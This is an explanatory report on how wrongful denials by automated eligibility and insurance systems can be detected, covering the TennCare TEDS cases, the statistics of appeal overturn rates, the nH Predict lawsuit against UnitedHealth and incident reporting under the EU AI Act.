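# Detecting wrongful denials by automated decision systems

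## What a wrongful denial is and why it can go unseen

Governments, insurers and banks use software to decide, or help decide, who gets welfare payments, medical cover, credit and care. Sometimes the software rejects someone who qualifies. Such a wrongful denial can do serious damage and go unnoticed, because its first effect is that something doesn't happen. A payment doesn't arrive, for example, or a patient puts off an appointment. Finding these errors is a problem for administrative law, statistics and the sociology of disputes, and there is no agreement on where to look for them.

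DiJuana Davis, a mother in Nashville, lost her health insurance this way in 2019. TennCare, which runs Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) in Tennessee, was moving its files into TEDS, a new eligibility system built by the consultancy Deloitte. Davis's old case number matched another family's, and the conversion merged the two households. After that, TennCare sent her letters, including requests for information, to a wrong address. It received no reply, and on August 26 TEDS ended coverage for Davis and her five children. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the class action *A.M.C. v. Smith*.

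Davis found out three days later, when she phoned the call centre. She had to forgo an operation that TennCare had already approved. On October 17 the agency recognised its mistake and backdated the family's cover to close the gap. But by the time Davis tried again to have the operation, she was pregnant and could not. She had significant complications that, the court found, the surgery would have spared her.

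Anyone who opened the files afterwards would find little wrong. Coverage was backdated, so the more than seven weeks without insurance now appear as insured. The appeal is closed, and a notice told the family that TennCare had resolved the issue. There is no bill for the operation because it never took place. The complications presumably led to bills, but nothing in a hospital bill would connect them to a badly sorted address.

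Davis's appeal left a record of her case. The same conversion also put other people in the wrong household, and the court found that TennCare had no way of knowing who they were. TennCare relied on them to appeal or apply again.

The plaintiffs won, at least in part, on ten of the fifteen questions the court had certified, and failed to prove the rest. The Tennessee Justice Center, one of the groups representing them, lists the case as ongoing on its *Litigation* page. In *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, Pradhan and Liss (2024) counted 25 states that had awarded Deloitte eligibility contracts, with 53 million Medicaid enrollees between them. That figure shows how many people are exposed to similar systems, but not how many wrongly lost coverage.

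### Entitlement as the yardstick

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or largely determines one that an official then confirms. TEDS is one, since it can decide eligibility with no human involved. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also covers systems whose output an officer must approve, but it leaves out software that only applies straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, such as a minimum age. That exclusion suits a directive about software that replaces or assists human judgement, but this report has to include rule-following software. It took no judgement to see that Davis qualified, and the system still went wrong over an address.

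A denial is any decision to refuse, suspend, end or cut a person's benefit or service. It is wrongful if the person was entitled to that benefit or service under the rules in force. A harsh rule therefore produces no wrongful denials if it is applied correctly, even when it causes hardship. A denial made through an unlawful procedure is not necessarily wrongful either. More than 179,000 TennCare enrollees received notices that cited a 95-page compendium of rules instead of the specific rule behind the decision. The court held that this broke the law, but some of those enrollees had presumably stopped qualifying, so the figure is not a count of wrongful denials.

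Denials for non-response, a person's failure to answer a request for evidence, can be hard to classify. Davis's case is easy because she never got the letters. Suppose instead that a woman who meets every condition receives the letter but doesn't answer it. Under Tennessee's rules, if she sends the papers within 90 days of losing coverage, the agency must restore it back to the date it ended. After 90 days she loses that right, even though her income and residence haven't changed. Whether her denial is wrongful depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side must produce evidence and who loses if none is produced.

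A wrongly denied person suffers a harm of omission, which is harm from not receiving what one was due rather than from something done to one. The reason for including the words "was due" depends on what counts as harm. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) complain in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that most writing on algorithmic harm never defines the term. The writing that does usually borrows from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. For Feinberg, a harm is a setback to someone's interests, which leaves her worse off than she would have been if the activity in question had not occurred.

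When an office wrongly refuses an applicant a benefit she has never had, she is no worse off than she was before, or than she would be if the office had never opened her form. She is worse off only compared with how she would be if the office had paid what it owed. For omissions, then, the baseline has to be what the person was entitled to. Without that baseline, nothing distinguishes her from anyone else who is short of money.

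Feinberg also distinguished harms from wrongs, either of which can occur without the other. To wrong someone is to treat her unjustly, through a morally indefensible act or omission. Diberardino and colleagues give the example of a job seeker whom one firm's hiring algorithm rejects for belonging to a protected class, and who happily takes a job elsewhere. The firm wronged her but perhaps did not harm her. A justified layoff harms a worker without wronging her. Both kinds of case occur in benefits programs. One family wrongly loses its insurance for a month in which nobody falls ill, while another, a few dollars over the income limit, suffers badly from a correct refusal. A search that starts from visible suffering will find the second family and miss the first.

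Diberardino and colleagues describe weaknesses in the Feinberg account. People who have adapted to a bad situation may not feel a setback that others would see at once. The comparison with what would otherwise have happened also gives odd results when one harm prevents a greater one, since the victim is then no worse off than she would have been. Testing each denial against the rules avoids both problems, but it gives no grounds for objecting to the rules themselves.

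In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, the legal scholar Lu (2025) asks why such harms go unnoticed. Lu sorts them into four types (eroded privacy, undermined autonomy, diminished equality and impaired safety) and argues that they get worse when operators are unaccountable and outsiders can't inspect the systems. Lu describes the harms as typically small and intangible, accumulating while the victims remain unaware of them. This seems half right for wrongful denials. The Tennessee system was opaque and its operators faced little accountability, but a lost operation is a large and tangible harm. People missed the link between the harm and the error, which can be as hard to see when the harm is large as when it is small.

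### One mistake with two names

A wrongful denial occurs when a system treats an entitled person as not entitled. For a benefits office deciding whether each claimant is entitled, "positive" means entitled, so a wrongful denial is a false negative. But if a fraud-detection model flags an honest claimant and she loses her payments, its builders will call the same mistake a false positive, because for them "positive" means fraudulent.

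The confusion can be harmful. A vendor who offers to reduce a fraud model's false negatives is offering to miss fewer fraudsters. One simple way to do that is to lower the score at which the model raises a flag, but this also flags more honest people, which increases what the benefits office calls false negatives.

Percentages also need careful reading, because a model with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong in most of its accusations. In an invented population of 100,000 claimants, 1,000 commit fraud. A model flags 80% of the fraudsters, which is 800 people, and 2% of the 99,000 honest claimants, which is 1,980. Its builders can truthfully report a false-positive rate of 2%, but 1,980 of the 2,780 flags, or 71%, fall on honest people. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports an audit that found 93% of the fraud accusations from Michigan's unemployment system to be wrong.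 Like the 71%, that figure is a share of accusations, so we can't tell from it what fraction of all honest claimants the system accused.

### Four forms of denial

How much a person can see of a denial depends a good deal on its form. The most familiar form is refusal at application. Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, received Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit whose recipients automatically qualify for TennCare. After she lost her cover in September 2019, she reapplied twice, and TennCare refused her both times, wrongly saying that she fitted no eligible group. Refused applicants usually get a letter, but they have no earlier payment to miss and may conclude that the programme isn't for people like them.

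People often notice more easily when a cash benefit is suspended or terminated, because they were already receiving the money. But they discover that they have lost insurance only when they try to use it. Jackson Turner, a child, lost his TennCare cover in July 2018, while the older system was still running, after a renewal packet went unanswered. His mother, who says no packet came, learned of the loss the following March from his paediatrician.

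An award can also be too small. Curtis Amos is paralysed and needs eleven hours of professional nursing a day. In December 2022 TennCare approved him for continued cover and on the same day set his own contribution at $1,253 a month, his entire disability benefit. On appeal the agency found that it had relied on incorrect data. A count of refusals would have missed this error because TennCare had approved his cover.

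Finally, a system may never select or invite a person. Diberardino and colleagues discuss a commercial algorithm that assigned extra care to patients in a large hospital system. It used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was, which biased it against Black patients. A patient whom such a model passes over has not applied and gets no letter. Whether this is a wrongful denial in the strict sense depends on who was entitled to what under the programme's own rules. It is one if the sickest patients were entitled to the places.

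### From the denial to its discovery

Sociologists of law studied a version of this problem long before it arose in automated systems. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described three steps by which an injury becomes a legal dispute. The injured person must perceive the injury ("naming"), hold somebody responsible for it ("blaming"), and ask that party for a remedy ("claiming"). Most injuries drop out early, before any institution learns of them. Kritzer later described the process as a series of barriers, the first of which is recognising the injury. Fitzgerald and Dickins, in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, remark that many of the injuries nobody perceives "have no hope of being recorded".

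Fixing the defect behind an automated denial takes more steps, seven in all, because one successful claim corrects one case and may leave the defect in place.

The person has to learn of the denial. In August 2023 a TennCare worker ended Amos's coverage by mistake without notifying him, and his lawyers found out only because they checked his online account.

A person who trusts a denial notice has no reason to suspect an error and appeal. TennCare said in every termination notice that it had looked at the person "for different kinds of coverage". Michael Hill's sister therefore believed that TennCare had considered the category her brother belonged to, though she appealed anyway. TennCare had not properly considered that category, and the court found such statements misleading.

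The person denied has to be able to contest the decision. TennCare closed the Turners' appeal over Jackson as too late. Grusin and Edwards (2024), writing for the plaintiffs' side in *Case Explainer*, point out that the agency's written policy accepted a missing notice as a good reason for a late appeal, but its unwritten practice did not.

The person denied then has to go through with the appeal. Caudill appealed twice, but she avoided treatment while uninsured, partly because she doubted she could convince TennCare and partly because it had told her she might have to repay the cost of care received during an appeal. Others in her position may well decide not to appeal.

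A challenge to a decision is counted only if someone records it as a challenge. TennCare's call-centre staff were trained to suggest that callers who had missed the appeal deadline submit a new application. If a wrongly terminated person does so and succeeds, the agency records an approved application, and its appeal figures don't change.

Gilman argues that individual hearings are vital but cannot deal with the systemic harms of automated decisions. Each hearing concerns one claimant, and the next claimant has to start over, so someone has to pool the records.

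Someone also has to recognise a pattern. In 2020, for example, the experiences of Caudill, another plaintiff named Johnny Walker and others led TennCare to start double-checking with the Social Security Administration before relying on data that a person's Supplemental Security Income had stopped. A few well-understood cases can expose a defect that affects many people, if the cases reach someone who can trace the cause.

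Each step lets through only a share of what the previous step let through, so the losses compound. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Share that passes (illustrative) | Cases left of 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learns of the denial | 80% | 8,000 |
| Suspects an error | 40% | 3,200 |
| Is able to contest it | 75% | 2,400 |
| Does contest it | 25% | 600 |
| Contest goes on record | 80% | 480 |
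| Record joins a pool | 50% | 240 |

Each rate here is plausible, yet only 2.4% of the wrongful denials reach anyone who could see a pattern. Perfect record-keeping would raise the 240 to only 600, because the other 9,400 people never contested their denials. Felstiner and colleagues similarly worried that reforms that make courts easier to use may mostly help people whose problems have already become disputes.

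An analyst also cannot work out the total number of wrongful denials from the pool of 240, which might be 2.4% of 10,000 or 24% of 1,000. The mix of cases in the pool is misleading too. Suppose that half of the 10,000 are terminations, which 90% of people learn about, and half are failures to select, which 2% learn about, and that all later rates are the same as in the table. The pool will then hold 135 terminations and 3 failures to select, and an official reading it would reasonably but wrongly conclude that selection works well.

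A wrongful denial is harder to count than a car crash, which happens at a particular time and place and usually has a result that somebody besides the victim sees. A data breach can stay hidden for months, but it also has a time and place, and it leaves traces of an intruder who should never have been in the system. A wrongful denial may have a time stamp too, as Davis's did on August 26, but the entry looks just like a correct termination for non-response. Before the pandemic, TennCare was processing about 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 other eligibility reviews every month. The only witness to a wrongful denial may be the person denied, who may not know it was wrong.

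There are four main views on how to find such cases. The first relies on appeals and complaints, and often on the overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed. The second would have the organisations that run the systems file incident reports, as other industries do after accidents. The third favours a random recheck, in which a random sample of denied cases each get a fresh, independent decision. The argument for this is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Felstiner and colleagues saw the same possibility in another setting, where a researcher could identify home buyers injured by unfair loan contracts just by reading the loan documents. The fourth gathers reports directly from the people affected.

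Four disputed questions bear on all of these views. The first is how long the detection delay has lasted in the known welfare failures, and what ended it. The detection delay is the time from the first wrongful denials to the operator's acknowledgement that they are systematic. The second question is who should bear the burden of proof when a person's entitlement is in doubt. The third is whether anyone can estimate an error rate from selective labels, which are data that record the true outcome only for people who were accepted. The fourth is how many denied cases a monitoring scheme would have to recheck, and at what cost, to produce meaningful results.

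## Appeals and complaints as the way to find errors

Agencies and insurers rely mainly on appeals to catch wrongful denials, and there is a good case for doing so. An appeal deals with one person's facts, which statistics about the whole system leave out. If the person wins, the agency or insurer normally has to provide what it refused. TennCare found the incorrect data behind Curtis Amos's $1,253 monthly contribution when he appealed. Appeals should also cost little when decisions are right, since few people will fight a denial they believe is correct.

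Some lawyers and computer scientists argue that appeals can also expose faults in the system itself. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) write that contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively, "can be a valuable way to discover systemic errors". They want agencies to track the number and subject of challenges, because "a high rate of challenges may suggest flaws in the system". They say that if the flaws are bad enough, the agency may have to redesign the system or switch it off.

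American health insurers also point to reviews of their denials. In June 2025, 58 of them pledged to communicate better about appeals and to have medical professionals review every clinical denial, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the main public insurance programmes. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit discussed below, UnitedHealth Group agrees that independent organisations can overturn its denials and reinstate a patient's benefits. On this view, patients who think the insurer is wrong can seek a review, so there is little reason to re-examine the cases of those who don't object.

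A surge of appeals is worth investigating. But a small number of appeals does not show that an operator's denials are correct, because people can appeal only if they have the right and the means to do so.

### The rights behind an appeal

A person can appeal only if they know about the decision and the reasons for it, and if someone with authority is willing to review the decision. American, European and British law provide for this in different ways.

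In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process protects people who receive public benefits. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. The hearing must be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be ...", and lower courts have required notices that claimants can understand. The Court limited this principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing.

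Landau and colleagues would add duties for agencies that use automated systems. The notice should tell the person that software made or helped to make the decision, and what she would have to present to contest it. The agency should also be able to run the same inputs again and get the same output. Otherwise a reviewer may be unable to establish how the system reached the decision, particularly if the agency has since updated the software.

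Constitutional due process binds only the government. Gilman points out that private companies now in effect run many fraud-detection programmes, which makes it less clear when due process applies. Gilman adds that people who do enforce their rights often get a remedy years after the harm. Appeals against private insurers are based on statutes instead. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled people, a dispute can pass through five stages, from the insurer up to the Medicare Appeals Council. Federal rules also require a physician or another qualified professional to review a denial on medical grounds. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons, but it doesn't have to hear an appeal.

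European Union law puts more weight on human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. The person is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, which the Court of Justice interpreted in 2025 as an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The AI Act also provides for a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision.

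The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and then loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, though stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. If the Department for Work and Pensions refuses someone a benefit, she normally has to ask the department to reconsider, usually within a month, before she can appeal to an independent tribunal.

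The European and British rights to human intervention apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a system that recommends a denial for an official to approve may fall outside them. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But these rights offer little help to a patient whom an algorithm never selects for extra care, because she receives no decision to contest.

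### What an overturn rate can show

The most detailed figures come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. In 2024 these plans decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. These percentages imply about 470,000 appeals, fewer than one for every hundred requests, and about 380,000 reversals.

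The error rate for denials is neither the four in five that a critic might infer nor the 9% of all denials that reviewers have reversed, which an insurer might cite.

Suppose that people appeal a share *a* of all denials, and that reviewers overturn a share *v* of the denials they see. If reviewers always decide correctly, the wrongful denials they find amount to *av* of all denials. The other 1 − *a* never reach a reviewer. Let *w* be the share of these that are wrong. The share of all denials that are wrong is then

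*av* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Nobody knows *w*, the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, so the share of all denials that are wrong lies between *av* and *av* + (1 − *a*). For example, if people appeal 10% of denials (*a* = 0.1) and win 80% of those appeals (*v* = 0.8), anywhere from 8% to 98% of denials could be wrong.

The width of this range is 1 − *a*, so a higher overturn rate moves the whole range up without narrowing it. People would have to appeal 90% of denials for the range to be only ten percentage points wide.

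Patients rarely appeal denials in marketplace insurance, which individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act. The available data cover claims for care that patients have already received. In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims, or 19% of the total. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and that insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. At least 5,881 claims went on to an external reviewer.

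The table applies the formula to KFF's figures. Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals overturned | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% to 95.4% |
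| HealthCare.gov, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

The marketplace denials also need careful interpretation because many may not have left a patient with a bill. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information. If a doctor's office files a new claim instead of correcting a denied one, the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one. Tennessee's practice of steering people towards new applications similarly distorted its appeal figures.

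The lower end of each range is useful. Some 380,000 reversals in a year are enough to show that Medicare Advantage has a problem, whatever happened in the other cases. But this minimum depends heavily on how often people appeal. At Kaiser, an insurer that generally runs its own hospitals, patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials in 2024 and won 51% of the time, which gives a minimum of 0.8% of denials. At CVS Health they appealed 19.9%, and since Kaiser had the lowest overturn rate of the large insurers, the minimum for CVS must be at least 10%. The higher minimum doesn't mean CVS wrongly denies more requests than Kaiser. A regulator who ranked insurers by reversals would also give them a reason to make appealing harder.

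Reviewers sometimes decide wrongly. In the example with 10% appealed and 80% overturned, suppose that a quarter of the reversals went to people who did not qualify. The minimum share of denials that were wrongful then falls from 8% to 6%. If instead all the reversals were correct but half of the upheld denials were wrong, it rises to 9%. KFF also notes that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked the required documents. The patient may have qualified, but the insurer could not have known. Whether to count her denial as wrongful depends on who had to produce the evidence.

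These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the denials that nobody appealed. To reduce that uncertainty, someone has to review those denials directly, as federal auditors have done with samples of insurers' decisions.

### Who appeals, and who doesn't

People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, as do doctors who know which denials the insurer tends to reverse. If this selection effect is strong, most of the unappealed denials may be correct. If only 10% of them are wrong in the same example, then 17% of all denials are wrong, far below the 80% overturn rate.

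Selection can also make the overturn rate lower than the share of all denials that are wrong. A wrongly denied person may be too ill to appeal, or may have received a notice too vague for her to identify the mistake. If 90% of the unappealed denials are wrong, then 89% of all denials are wrong, which is higher than the overturn rate.

The American figures are only weak evidence about which kind of selection is stronger. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For certain ambulance journeys, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. We would expect this pattern if only people with strong cases appeal when appeals are rare. But for hospital outpatient services, people won only 22.2% of appeals, even though they appealed a smaller share of denials (6.6%) than for ambulance journeys. The three services also have different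 coverage rules, which makes them hard to compare.

The trend in Medicare Advantage suggests the opposite. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80% throughout. If people had already been appealing the strongest cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have dropped. There may have been many winnable denials in 2019 that nobody appealed, but the evidence is weak because the requests and the insurers' rules also changed over those years.

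In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Everyone in this group had already recognised that something was wrong, though not every problem was a denial. Not knowing about the right to appeal may be one reason so few did. Only 40% of all insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. The share who believed they had this right was lowest among people with marketplace plans, at 34%, compared with 45% in Medicaid and 58% in Medicare.

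Not knowing about the right to appeal can't be the whole explanation, since Medicare patients and their doctors appeal far fewer than 58% of denials. Appealing also takes effort and money. Landau and colleagues describe confusing procedures, burdensome paperwork and time away from work or from caring for relatives. Many of the people affected can't afford a lawyer, and free legal services can help only some of them. Doctors may appeal for their patients, but KFF notes that the process can be complicated and time-consuming for them too, so a busy practice may not appeal a denial it could get overturned.

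Nursing home residents also hesitate to appeal because they could have to pay for a longer stay if they lose, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for the long-term care industry. Residents with savings can take that risk more easily than those without, regardless of how strong their cases are.

Most of these obstacles have little to do with whether the denial was right. A person who doesn't know she can appeal won't do so, whether or not she qualified. An operator therefore has no good reason to assume that unappealed denials are correct. They may still be wrong less often than the overturn rate suggests, because confidence in one's case surely affects some decisions to appeal. The survey can't show how large that effect is.

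Complaints are harder to interpret than appeals. A complaint may concern a rude clerk or a long wait, and it often ends without anyone deciding whether the person was entitled to the benefit, so complaints provide no equivalent of an overturn rate. A low number of complaints is also weak evidence that decisions are correct. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, received few complaints while it was wrongly stopping families' child benefit. Complaints are most useful for finding the causes of errors. If several people describe the same missing letter, an analyst can search for others who should have received it.

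Appeals can also reveal the causes of errors, but only to someone who can see many of the decisions. Tribunal rulings against Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, were not published.

### What insurers published in 2026

A 2024 CMS rule required insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal marketplace to post their 2025 prior-authorisation figures on their websites by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 14 large insurers. The figures below are for standard (non-urgent) requests.

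| Market | Requests denied | Appeals overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The rule did not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, and without that number nobody can calculate even the minimum share of denials that were wrong. An insurer that reports overturning 90% of appeals may have reversed nine denials or 90,000. A reported rate of 0% may mean that the insurer rejected every appeal or that it received none.

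Some insurers overturn far more of their denials on appeal than others. In Medicare Advantage, Centene overturned more than 90% of the denials that people appealed and Kaiser 40%. In Medicaid, UnitedHealth overturned 81%, while the other insurers with comparable figures ranged from 22% to 48%. A high rate could result from careless initial decisions or from generous reviewers. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that this may make the plans review their denials more closely at the first appeal. If so, part of the gap between 67% and 43% comes from the appeal system, and the initial decisions in Medicare Advantage may be no worse.

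The figures for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) are also too different in scope and method to show a fall. The 2024 figure covers urgent and standard requests at all insurers, while the 2025 figure covers only standard requests at the six largest. KFF also weighted the 2025 average by enrolment because it had no counts of appeals.

Even the denial rates are hard to use without counts. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of its Medicare Advantage requests and Elevance only 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per enrollee and Elevance 3.0, so each denied about 13 requests per hundred enrollees. The 2025 figures can also look inconsistent. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) cites a 95% approval rate for Medicare Advantage from the website of UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm. KFF's later analysis put the company's denial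 rate for standard Medicare Advantage requests at 17%. The two figures may pool different requests or weight them differently, but readers can't check that from the percentages alone.

In April 2026, CMS proposed a rule that would make insurers publish counts, use standard denominators and report how many requests remain denied after appeal (CMS, 2026). Outsiders could then calculate the share of denials that people appeal and, from that, the range, which would probably still be very wide. Insurers would not have to break the figures down by type of service, so a fault that affected only wheelchair requests, for example, could go unnoticed in the totals.

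### The 90% claim about nH Predict

In November 2023, relatives of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Their case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, made one overturn rate widely known. It concerns care after a hospital stay, mostly in nursing facilities, and nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs say that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates how long she will need care and when she should leave. They allege that UnitedHealth cut off payment based on these estimates, overriding patients' own doctors, and told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length.

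The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew the model had a 90% error rate. They base this figure on their allegation that more than 90% of denials "are reversed" through internal appeals or hearings before administrative law judges. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes social media posts that still presented the 90% figure as breaking news in September 2026.

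Even if the allegation is true, the 90% covers only denials that were appealed. The plaintiffs say that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. The 0.2% is doubtful because the plaintiffs took it from a KFF study of marketplace plans. With the 11.5% that KFF found for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage, the range is about 10% to 99%. That rate may not apply to decisions to end a stay already under way either.

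It is also unclear how many of the reversed denials involved nH Predict. The tool predicts a length of stay, so a direct test of its accuracy would compare its predictions with the care that patients turned out to need. One patient could also account for several reversals if, as the plaintiffs allege, UnitedHealth asks for updated records and starts the process again when someone wins an appeal.

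UnitedHealth Group denies all of this. In its answer of September 4, 2026, it adds that the 90% figure appears to relate to market-wide data that include other companies' plans. It admits that appeals were filed for Lokken, who had broken his leg and ankle, and that his care after the denial was not covered. His case therefore seems to fall outside the alleged 90%. Under the usual reading of an overturn rate, the denial would count as correct, which his estate disputes.

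UnitedHealth Group gave a fuller account in February in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who alone make denials and do so "without relying on nH Predict". The company describes the tool as a way to plan for a patient's discharge, but says coordinators also use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care. Each review can lead to a denial, so the tool could affect who loses cover, and when, even if no physician looks at its output.

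The case is moving slowly. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law preempts most of the claims but let two proceed, The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Those two accuse UnitedHealth of breaking its contracts with patients and of failing to carry them out in good faith. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge largely sided with the plaintiffs in a dispute over documents, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. At a hearing on September 1, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to October 14. In its answer three days later, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not certified a class, so the suit did not yet formally represent anyone beyond the named plaintiffs.

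Even if the plaintiffs win their case against UnitedHealth Group, the verdict may not establish how many of the denials were wrong. According to the company's account of the 2025 ruling, the court dismissed the claims that would have required it to decide whether patients were entitled to more care. The remaining question is whether the company kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

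## Incident reports from the organisations that run the systems

Appeals rely on the people denied to find errors. Under the second view, the organisations that build and run the systems would have to find errors and report serious failures to a regulator.

One argument for requiring operators to report incidents is that they hold the records. Jackson Turner's mother could say that no renewal packet had come, but only TennCare could check how many other packets had failed to arrive. An operator can also find out which version of the software made a decision, what data it used and what it decided about everyone else. A legal duty to report by a deadline gives staff a reason to search these records and makes it risky for managers to ignore the results. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the European Union's new reporting duty as an "early warning system"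 that should help authorities identify harmful patterns.

Pooled reports have worked well in other fields. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and many countries set up schemes for reporting suspected drug reactions after the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s. A doctor who sees one unusual reaction may think little of it, but an agency that receives twenty reports about the same drug can investigate. In both fields, however, the people who file reports have usually seen something go wrong, while the staff behind a wrongful denial often haven't.

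### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act will require incident reports for some of the software that decides on benefits, credit and insurance. Whether a wrongful denial must be reported depends on the kind of system, the kind of harm and the date.

For the Act to apply, the system must first count as AI. The Act covers software that "infers" from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. Conventional eligibility software could therefore fall outside the Act, even if it wrongly rejected many people.

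The system must also be high-risk, which depends on whether its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. One listed use is deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, or whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Another is credit scoring, for which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of someone being denied a loan because of their score. The list also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention decisions on insurance claims. A tool like nH Predict might therefore not be high-risk if a private European insurer used it to decide when to stop paying for care, though it probably would be if a public health service did so.

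The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The reporting duty can therefore cover a system that recommends denials for an official to approve, even if the right to human intervention under data protection law does not.

An incident or malfunction of a high-risk system becomes a "serious incident" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

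- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provision on fundamental rights matters most for denials, since a person can lose a benefit without falling ill or having any property damaged. It doesn't contain the word "serious", so read literally, one infringement would be enough. But under the Commission's draft, operators should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). The Commission wants to avoid sending authorities reports that call for no action. One of its examples of a reportable case is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

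Many operators will have to report only about fundamental rights under the AI Act, because the Act limits their duty in this way when another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty. The European Commission applies this limit to banks and insurers that must report computer failures under financial law, and to central government bodies that must report disruptions to essential services.

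The provider, usually the company that developed the system, is mainly responsible for reporting. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must tell the provider and the authorities immediately when it identifies a serious incident. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations.

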